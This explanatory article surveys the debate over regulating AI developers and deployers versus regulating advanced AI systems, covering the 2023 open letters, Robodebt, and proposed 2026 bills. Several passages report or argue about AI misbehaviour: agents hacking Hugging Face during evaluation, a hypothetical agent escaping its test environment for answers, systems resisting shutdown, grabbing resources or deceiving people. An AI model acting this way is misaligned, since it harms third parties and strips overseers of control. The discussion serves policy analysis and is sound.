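# Regulating powerful actors and regulating advanced AI: whether the two tasks compete or complement each other

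## Two targets of regulation: the people in charge and the AI systems

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) uses law and public policy to limit the harm that AI does. Lawmakers can regulate the people and organisations that train AI models (developers) and those that use the finished systems (deployers), such as employers, hospitals and police forces. They can also regulate the AI systems themselves, especially the most capable general-purpose models, which come from a few companies known as frontier developers. Some scholars and campaigners think the main danger comes from the companies, officials and governments that build and use AI. Others think it comes from systems that humans may fail to control. Both groups want regulation, but they have argued for years over whether work on one danger hinders work on the other.

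An actor-directed rule binds a person or an organisation. For example, under a duty to report incidents, a company whose AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) breaks into someone else's network must tell a public agency within a set number of days, and it pays a fine if it doesn't. The duty is the same however capable the agent is.

A system-directed rule applies when an AI system has a certain property. Suppose a law requires testing whether a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, and bans the release of any model that can. A university laboratory and a trillion-dollar company face the same ban, because it depends only on the test result.

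A model cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so ultimately people obey or break both rules. An executive who hides a bad test result defeats the release ban, just as a manager who hides a break-in defeats the reporting duty. The two rules differ in what triggers them, and lawmakers can combine triggers. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), some members of the US Congress want certain AI companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Such a duty would apply to selected companies and set a requirement for their systems.

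### Four kinds of harm

People who disagree about which target to regulate often have different harms in mind. The most familiar harms are those that deployers cause with ordinary systems. For example, an employer might screen job applicants with software that marks down candidates from one ethnic group, and the applicants never learn why they were rejected. Researchers at DAIR (2023), an independent AI research institute, pointed to migrants who face "digital border walls" and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. In such cases, the technology may work just as its operator wants.

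People can also misuse a system that somebody else built and runs, as when a criminal gang gets a public chatbot to write the code for an attack on a hospital. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) emphasized this kind of harm in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever damage a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. The claim about timing is plausible, since a system needs less skill to work with a human accomplice than to act alone, but it leaves open how bad the later danger from rogue AI would be.

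A third possibility is that those who control AI use it to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group takes power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of these people. For example, a president whose officers refuse to fire on a crowd could send armed drones instead. Power concentration, which can happen without a coup, is the gathering of economic, political or military power in few hands, beyond effective checks. Lazar and colleagues were referring to this when they wrote that the greatest risks of past technologies came from the people who controlled them and used them to accumulate power and wealth. They argued in general terms and did not work through an example of how such a seizure would happen.

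Loss of control is a different danger, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and nobody can readily stop or correct them. An agent told to pass a test might break out of its test environment and attack other people's computers to get the answers. Frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as AP reported. In the extreme case, the systems are so capable that humans never regain control. This would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers working to prevent loss of control use the term alignment for the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims it is meant to have. Alignment does not settle whose aims those should be, and a perfectly aligned drone army would be very useful to the president in the example above.

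In the first three cases, somebody wants the harmful act or at least tolerates it. In a loss of control, nobody in charge wants or tolerates it, but somebody may have been careless. A developer who skips tests to beat a competitor, for example, is partly responsible for what follows. The same type of rule can also address more than one kind of harm. A test before release can keep a dangerous tool from the criminal gang, and a reporting duty can reveal a loss of control.

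### How the dispute hardened in 2023

The quarrel predates the chatbots that made it famous. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum wrote of "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing AI, and "futurists", who wanted it to go to radically transformative future AI. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) recounts this distinction and describes the two groups as already hostile to each other. In 2023 the quarrel reached newspapers and heads of government.

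In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter is best known for its warning about losing control of civilisation, but the signatories wanted to constrain the people in charge as well as the AI systems. They objected to leaving decisions about that risk to "unelected tech leaders", and they asked for new regulators, outside audits and liability for the harm that AI causes.

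"Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models, was cited in the letter's first footnote, and on 31 March DAIR published a reply from the team that wrote it. They argued that the harms of AI follow from the acts of people and corporations, and that accountability lies with builders, not artifacts. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" hides who is responsible. They wanted the law to require companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. The two texts overlap a good deal, since the team endorsed the letter's positions on watermarking synthetic media and on unelected leaders, but they rejected its emphasis. In mid-May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar plea to turn from science fiction to the problems of today.

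On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The March letter had made a demand of the laboratories, but now their heads were giving the warning themselves. As PBS noted, the statement proposed no specific remedy. The organisers added that the harms people already feel also need attention. Lazar and colleagues answered at once that the executives wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also to serve as the trusted firefighters.

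In June the editors of *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to the philosopher Huw Price, they dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering and suggested that it helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, called that response "little short of reckless". He was not neutral, having signed the March letter, but he objected to the editors' method, saying they had set aside a possible catastrophe without the expertise to rule it out.

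### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Commentators came to distinguish the two sides by time, calling discrimination, surveillance and exploitation "near-term" issues and loss of control a "long-term" one. Prunkl and Whittlestone had pointed out three years earlier that these labels conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far into the future its effects reach (impacts), how well anyone understands the issue (certainty) and how large the harm could be (extremity). Each is a matter of degree and can vary separately from the others. For example, a biased system in use today may entrench inequalities for generations, which makes it near-term in capabilities and long-term in impacts. Researchers who use only the two categories tend to overlook such cases.

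The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, defending Bostrom, pointed out that his argument never assumed such AI was near. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important it was to work on the danger and whether anyone could make progress on it yet.

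Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, extended the criticism to the camps themselves, which they call "Ethics" and "Alignment" and treat as caricatures. They argue that "near-term" is the wrong label for bias and inequality, which will trouble societies for the foreseeable future, and that "long-term" is probably wrong for failures of control, which could do significant harm within a decade. The attacks of 2026 support at least the second point, though they fell far short of catastrophe. Drawing on published arguments, open letters and social media posts, they find that people in both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same policies. They did not survey how many people hold each mixture of views, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

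They still identify real differences, the deepest of which is over how likely AI beyond human control is. People near the "Alignment" stereotype expect continued progress to make it possible eventually, while those near the "Ethics" stereotype consider the prospect negligible for the foreseeable future. There is also a difference in values, as some want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while others prioritize those who are worst off today.

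How soon a risk might arise is a poor guide to whether regulation should target people or AI systems. An AI-enabled coup might require systems far more advanced than today's, which would make it a "long-term" risk, but the culprits would still be people.

### Three meanings of "either-or"

Someone who says that society must choose between regulating powerful people and regulating advanced AI may be making any of three claims. The ranking claim is that one danger is worse or more pressing than the other. The rationing claim is that attention, money and legislative time are scarce, so devoting them to one danger leaves less for the other. The interference claim is that a remedy for one danger makes the other worse. Critics of the extinction statement made all three claims, often together, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

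How people rank the risks of AI depends on the probability of each harm, its size and their values. Lazar and colleagues ranked by urgency, putting present harms first because those are certain, while runaway AI, they thought, awaited a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Price replied with a principle of risk management, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. He used commercial aviation as a yardstick. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, which he suggested as a crude upper limit on the risk that people might accept from AI that threatens the species. The principle is a good reason to take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't show that loss of control should come first. Applying it also requires some estimate of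 probability, which many critics say those who warn about loss of control lack.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed managing AI risks as companies manage theirs, by charting likelihood against impact. They tentatively placed runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. A risk manager deals with both, each in proportion, so even if people agreed on which risk was greater, the other would still need attention.

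The rationing claim depends on whether the budget is fixed. Sætra and Danaher quote the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who argued that research funding and attention are limited. That is plainly true of a single grant programme or a single week of parliamentary time. But public concern about AI as a whole can grow, and a scandal over one danger may bring in people who then hear about the other. According to Bristow and colleagues, one of the points on which the camps disagree is how far resources are "zero-sum".

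Interference is the most serious of the three because more money and attention would not fix it. Lazar and colleagues alleged it when they wrote that the rules industry leaders proposed against rogue AI would cement those leaders' power. For example, a licence to train large models could cost so much that only the largest firms could afford it. Critics often added a charge about motive. Sætra and Danaher report that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" by an elite that wanted to consolidate the status quo. But a law's effects can differ from its supporters' motives, and even a sincere safety campaigner may draft one that entrenches the biggest companies. Efforts to limit corporate power can also interfere with AI safety. A law that forced large developers to share their models with rivals would spread power more widely, but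 it would also put dangerous systems into more hands.

Economists call two measures complements when each is more useful with the other in place, and substitutes when each is less useful. The reporting duty and the release ban could well be complements, since the designers of the test would learn what to look for from reports of real incidents.

A person can accept one of the three claims and reject the rest. Price granted that time and money are finite but, unlike Riedl, concluded that scarcity is a reason to study the two dangers together and avoid wasteful specialisation. A competition lawyer might decline to rank the dangers, see ample resources for both and still oppose a licensing law because of whom it would favour. An official who thinks loss of control is much the graver danger might see no conflict between a release test and strict limits on police use of AI. Refuting one claim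 also does not refute the others. For example, proof that newspapers cover both dangers would not help a legislator judge whether a particular licence protects incumbents.

By December 2026, AP reported, AI industry leaders had joined advocacy groups and technical experts in urging Congress to intervene, although it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, only a growing patchwork of state rules and a voluntary accord that the heads of leading AI companies had signed with President Trump in September.

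## The case for regulating companies and governments first

People who want companies and governments regulated before advanced AI start from harm that has already happened. Investigators can usually identify the police force, employer or ministry responsible, and courts and legislatures have long experience with such organisations. A judge can order a company to compensate its victims, a competition authority can break it up, and a city council can forbid its police to use a tool. Nobody has comparable experience with machines that escape control. The underlying claim is that an AI system can do damage only with the money, data and authority that some organisation gives it.

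### Harm without superintelligence

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, became known for a 2018 study in which commercial face-analysis software misidentified the gender of up to a third of darker-skinned women but under 1% of lighter-skinned men. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), she argued that an AI system can kill people without being superintelligent. A self-driving car can fail to detect a pedestrian, and police can draw their guns on someone whom software has wrongly flagged as a suspect. Other harms are slower, as when hospital software wrongly puts a patient at the back of the queue. She calls people harmed by AI "excoded". The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) includes her list of people falsely arrested because of AI, among them Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid. The list is proof that such arrests happen,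 but it can't be used to estimate how often.

Buolamwini also doubts the sincerity of companies that warn about existential risk while selling the technology. She points out that a company is free not to release tools it thinks could end humanity. But she wants governments to prevent lethal AI, and she supports the long campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. Such a ban would cover any weapon that selects its own targets, whoever owned it, so even a leading advocate of regulating companies and governments first wants some rules directed at the AI systems themselves.

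The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, sees individual harms as symptoms of that power. Its annual report, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. The report traces that power to around 2012, when researchers found that they could improve AI models substantially just by using more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already had both, and they quickly hired the talent as well. New AI companies still depend on them for computing infrastructure and access to customers.

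Brennan and colleagues propose a "zero trust" agenda, under which lawmakers would never rely on a company's good intentions. It would ban the most harmful uses of AI, regulate every stage of a system's life and stop companies from evaluating themselves. They also want to break up big companies and help workers organise to gain a say in how their employers use AI.

They say their argument holds whether or not the technology works well. This matters because they also called AI a bubble and stressed how often it fails at basic tasks. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which is hard to reconcile with their view that AI products are feeble. Their argument about power still holds, since a tool that works gives its owner more power than one that doesn't.

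The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that those who warn loudest about existential risk, including the AI companies themselves, have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It says that describing AI as all-powerful attracts users and investment and encourages governments to race China for it. The companies can then pose as guardians, a complaint Lazar and colleagues had made in 2023. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* adds a financial motive, since a controlled slowdown would partly freeze the lead of the top two American laboratories just as they prepare to sell shares to the public. Its writer still takes the safety concerns seriously, and rightly, because a warning can be true even if an executive profits from it.

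### Where a system gets its reach

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, that a superintelligent AI would still depend on people for a long time. When one species wipes out another, they write, it does so by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. AI can do none of these alone, because people supply its electricity, build its chips and repair its data centres. Somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories and power stations before an AI system could do without humans. For it to kill on a huge scale, a government would probably have to give it control of weapons first.

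Richards and colleagues call these steps "checkpoints", at which people could see the danger growing and intervene. They accept that AI could cause millions of deaths by accident, for example through a fault in an automated nuclear strike system, but they think the cause would more likely be a flawed and fairly stupid system. They conclude that extinction by rogue AI deserves some research but should not be a global priority, partly because that would draw attention away from existing harms.

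This argument is stronger against the risk of extinction than against the risk of losing control in general. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI was already paying for, so they didn't need an automated mine or a chip factory.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reached a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In a guide for their newsletter of the same name, they again argue that a new capability affects society through a long chain of events, in which companies build products, people learn to use them and institutions adapt. Because benefits and risks arrive only at deployment, they argue, governments can shape them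 at that stage and worry less about how fast the models improve. For instance, a model that can diagnose diseases affects no patient until a doctor uses it, and the doctor already faces malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices.

The events of 2026 weaken one step in this argument. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so the damage came before any customer had deployed them. A law that regulated only hospitals, employers and other deployers would not have covered the attack, but a law that bound OpenAI as the developer would have.

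These authors would not support the same legislation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, while Brennan and colleagues welcome the US government's attempt to break up Google's advertising business. The *Noema* essay predicts that general-purpose AI will help produce clean power, but the AI Now Institute wants society to reject pursuing ever-larger models. They also disagree about whether researchers who warn of extinction are sincere. Richards and colleagues believe that most are.

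Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, and much of their advice is about how to get its benefits. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they prefer spreading many defences across society (resilience) to keeping dangerous capabilities in a few hands (nonproliferation). They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument against drastic measures does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. They can therefore oppose requiring a licence to train large models and still support strict rules for whoever uses them.

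### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people using simple arithmetic. Officials in the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, devised the scheme to recover overpayments. In 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, took the proposal to cabinet, and the government expected to save more than A$1 billion. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had already warned that the method did not appear consistent with the legislation. The cabinet papers omitted this warning, and the commission found that Morrison had allowed his colleagues to be misled, which he denies.

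Australian law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The department's software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims unemployment benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software spreads across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. Unless she can find payslips that may be years old, the department sends her a bill.

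Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. With the automated system, the department could start about that many investigations in a week. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

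The department launched the full scheme in 2016 and abandoned its central method in November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Refunds began in 2020. In September 2025, ten years after the cabinet decision, the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

A legal check should have ended the scheme much sooner. People could challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and in March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal kept its first-level rulings private, and the department did not file an appeal, which would have led to a published decision. Other victims therefore never heard of Carney's reasoning, and the department kept sending bills for more than two years.

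The software would have passed a test for dangerous capabilities because it only divided and compared numbers. Requiring the government to publish its lawyers' advice, or to stop the scheme after an adverse ruling, could have spared most of the victims. Robodebt therefore strongly supports regulating the institution first. But it should also worry anyone who relies on checkpoints, because officials had several clear chances to intervene and did not take them.

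A modern language model played a comparable part in the United States in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, was looking for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former soldiers. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025), by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, describes how a DOGE engineer with no health care background wrote a program that used an AI model to identify "munchable", or dispensable, contracts. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The results listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, and labeled over 2,000 as munchable.

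ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts from the list that the department had since cancelled. The department said that its staff reviewed the recommendations, so it is unclear how much the model influenced the cancellations. The engineer said that nobody should run his code and simply follow its output. A better model would have misread fewer contracts, but Robodebt's problems went beyond what better arithmetic could fix. In both cases, officials chose to let a crude tool influence public services, and an inspector or a court could have held them to account for that choice.

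### Corporations as misaligned machines

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that keeps improving itself until it has covered the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that this describes technology companies well, because they pursue growth and crush their competitors without asking whether the goal is worth the damage. He thought technology executives imagined such machines because their own businesses worked that way.

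The comparison helps explain how organisations can do great harm without malice. An organisation needs only a goal that omits something people value and the power to pursue it. Robodebt's goal was to save money, and a false debt counted towards the savings until somebody successfully challenged it. Changing the goal can therefore do more than replacing the staff. If a company has to pay for the damage it does, for example, that damage becomes a cost in its own accounts. Facebook deleted a billion faceprints, the digital records its software used to recognise users, around the time of a US$650 million settlement over claims that it collected face data without their consent.

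Chiang's essay is a reason to regulate companies, but the comparison does not show that misaligned AI is imaginary. If an organisation of people can pursue a bad goal for years despite courts and journalists, a machine that pursues one with no humans inside it might be harder to stop. The essay is therefore also a reason to take alignment seriously.

A company also consists of people who can refuse an order, leak a document or go to prison. Chiang acknowledged that the humans in charge are capable of judgement, but he thought that capitalism did not reward them for using it. Robodebt supports both points. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the debts, warned her superiors that the department was taking money from people who did not owe it. They carried on, but her testimony later helped the royal commission establish what they had known. Regulators cannot count on similar warnings or testimony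 from a misaligned AI system. The threat of prison does not deter software, and copies of the same model may all share one flaw, whereas employees each have their own conscience.

### Systems that act without instruction

The main objection to starting with companies and governments is that laws on present harms generally depend on finding a person who made a bad decision, such as averaging incomes in Australia or giving the contracts to a language model. If a company tells an agent to summarise its accounts and the agent breaks into a rival's network to compare them, no manager asked for the break-in, and a law on discrimination or surveillance would not cover it. The rival might also struggle to prove that anyone was negligent. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, goes further, disputing their view that people can control AI well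 enough without solving alignment and rejecting their advice to leave aside risks that are not yet immediate.

Those who would regulate companies first can argue that a company can be liable for harm its AI causes even if nobody ordered it. A tiger's owner must pay if it mauls someone, even though he never wanted that to happen, so he has a reason to build a better cage. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that nobody has a strong incentive to make a technology safe if nobody is clearly accountable when it goes wrong. In their view, people worried about present harms and people worried about existential risk already broadly agree that developers should pay for the damage done by unreasonably risky AI.

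In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to that year's attacks by arguing that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this explicit. They believe that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions. A company that expected to pay damages would have had more reason to take them. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, so that safety tools do not go unused. But they don't think liability is enough. They write that controlling agents is still an unsolved problem and will require sustained investment in research as the agents become more capable.

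The AI Now Institute focuses on market power. If the largest companies built ever-larger models because they already owned the data and computers, a less concentrated industry might have built something else. On this view, competition law affects which systems exist as well as who profits from them. Ownership plausibly shapes technology, but smaller companies would not necessarily build safer systems, and a crowded market could push every developer to skip tests.

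Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer that caused a trillion-dollar disaster would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so developers have too little reason to reduce a small chance of causing one. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no court in which to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor do not plan for that outcome because they expect people to keep control as AI improves. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

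## The case for controlling AI systems first

The case for controlling AI systems first starts from the possibility that these systems become able to improve themselves, which Narayanan and Kapoor mention only in a footnote. Such systems might surpass people at nearly every mental task, a level of ability researchers call superintelligence. If nobody could control a superintelligence, it would hardly matter whether an honest company or a brutal dictator had built it. On this view, the law should first stop anyone from building an AI that humans cannot control, and only then settle who may own and profit from other AI systems.

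The best-known defence of this position is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human will die, including the builders.

### Why the owner would not matter

The argument starts from the claim that AI could become more capable than humans. Nothing suggests that the human brain is the most capable mind possible, and a computer can run faster than a brain and copy its own programs. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace one route to superintelligence back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at doing so and quickly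 leave humans behind. The rest of the argument would also hold if AI overtook people slowly, but people would then have more time to notice problems.

The second step is that the system might not want what its trainers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow an AI rather than craft it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody can read its aims from those numbers. They compare this with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food. Humans ended up with a taste for sweetness, and they now make sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI that earns high scores for helping people might end up wanting something that merely coincided with helping them during training. Swoboda and colleagues use the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found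 that he couldn't eat, to describe a related problem. The sweetener problem can arise even if the trainers, unlike Midas, ask for exactly the right thing.

The next step in the argument is that an AI system could have reason to resist control. Almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, has plenty of resources and does not let anyone change its aim. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. For example, an AI built to prove theorems will prove none after its owner switches it off, and it will prove more if it takes over other people's computers. This holds even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake or hate anyone. The argument is stronger for agents that work towards a goal for days, which companies are now building, than for a program that translates one sentence and stops, because that program gains nothing by continuing to run.

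Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat people who tried to stop it, even though they cannot say how. They compare this to a beginner who can predict that a chess champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. They give the same answer to the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe. A superintelligence could get people to supply electricity, chips and repairs, by paying or deceiving them, until it no longer needed their help. This answer is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because nobody can examine a plan that humans supposedly cannot foresee.

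Suppose an elected government and a military junta are both trying to build a superintelligence. If they can control it, the government might use it to cure diseases and the junta to crush its opponents, so it matters a great deal who succeeds. If neither can control it, everyone dies, including the junta's leaders, no matter who builds it.

The importance of who owns an advanced AI system depends on the probability that its builder permanently loses control of it. A better owner improves the outcome only if that doesn't happen. If the probability is 95%, replacing a bad owner with a good one helps in one case out of twenty, whereas at 5% it helps in nineteen out of twenty. Yudkowsky and Soares put control first because they believe the probability is close to 100% with present methods.

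This calculation assumes that *p* is the same for every owner. But a cautious company might stop after a worrying test while a reckless one carried on. If the cautious company had a 20% chance of losing control and the reckless one a 60% chance, choosing the cautious company would lower the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that caution cannot make up for missing knowledge. They liken AI researchers to alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold however careful they were. This reply holds only if researchers know as little about AI as alchemists knew about chemistry.

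### A halt for everyone

If no owner can control a superintelligence, licensing the most trustworthy companies to build one would not help. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to its development that applies to every company and country. They suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. As a last resort, they want governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the rules.

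Companies that want to stop also have a reason to prefer a rule for everyone, since a company that stops alone may lose to its competitors. According to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would too.

MIRI also supports weaker measures. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises a Senate bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to give the government their data, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and other details before deployment. The government would then know what the companies were building. But disclosure required only before deployment would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack.

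Some lawmakers have tried to separate loss of control from human misuse. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, describes a bill that leaves aside AI "as a tool in human hands" to focus on the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence and restrict the abilities that might lead to it. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill, but bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

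### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 23 September. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from developing or deploying a superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar changed the definition in their proposed ban. At first, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That might have outlawed an existing product. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that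 equals human reasoning. The later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires a system to exceed humans "across most domains".

A system also counts as a superintelligence if it can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This part of the definition depends on what the system can do, so it would apply whether the system acted for itself or on a general's orders. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

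The bill would also immediately pause work on less extreme systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems whose training takes at least 10^25 operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, while 10,000 such chips working together would need less than 12 days. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

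Nobody can measure whether a system exceeds humans in most domains until somebody has built it, so the bill also lists "precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials. The difference matters because today's chatbots can already write a convincing lie, so a literal ban on the ability to deceive might cover many of them.

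Under Sen. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A new department would supervise the removal of dangerous AI abilities, such as defying a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

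The sponsors wanted compulsory rules partly because they distrusted promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Sanders' office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or delay work that got ahead of their safeguards, and accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to follow through. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump had told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

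### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November 2026, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a memo proposing a limit that could rise over time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their concern differs from that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear a system with the wrong aims.

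Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The first is to limit how far AI surpasses people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models go beyond a given level of ability. At the initial level, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what their models are doing. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

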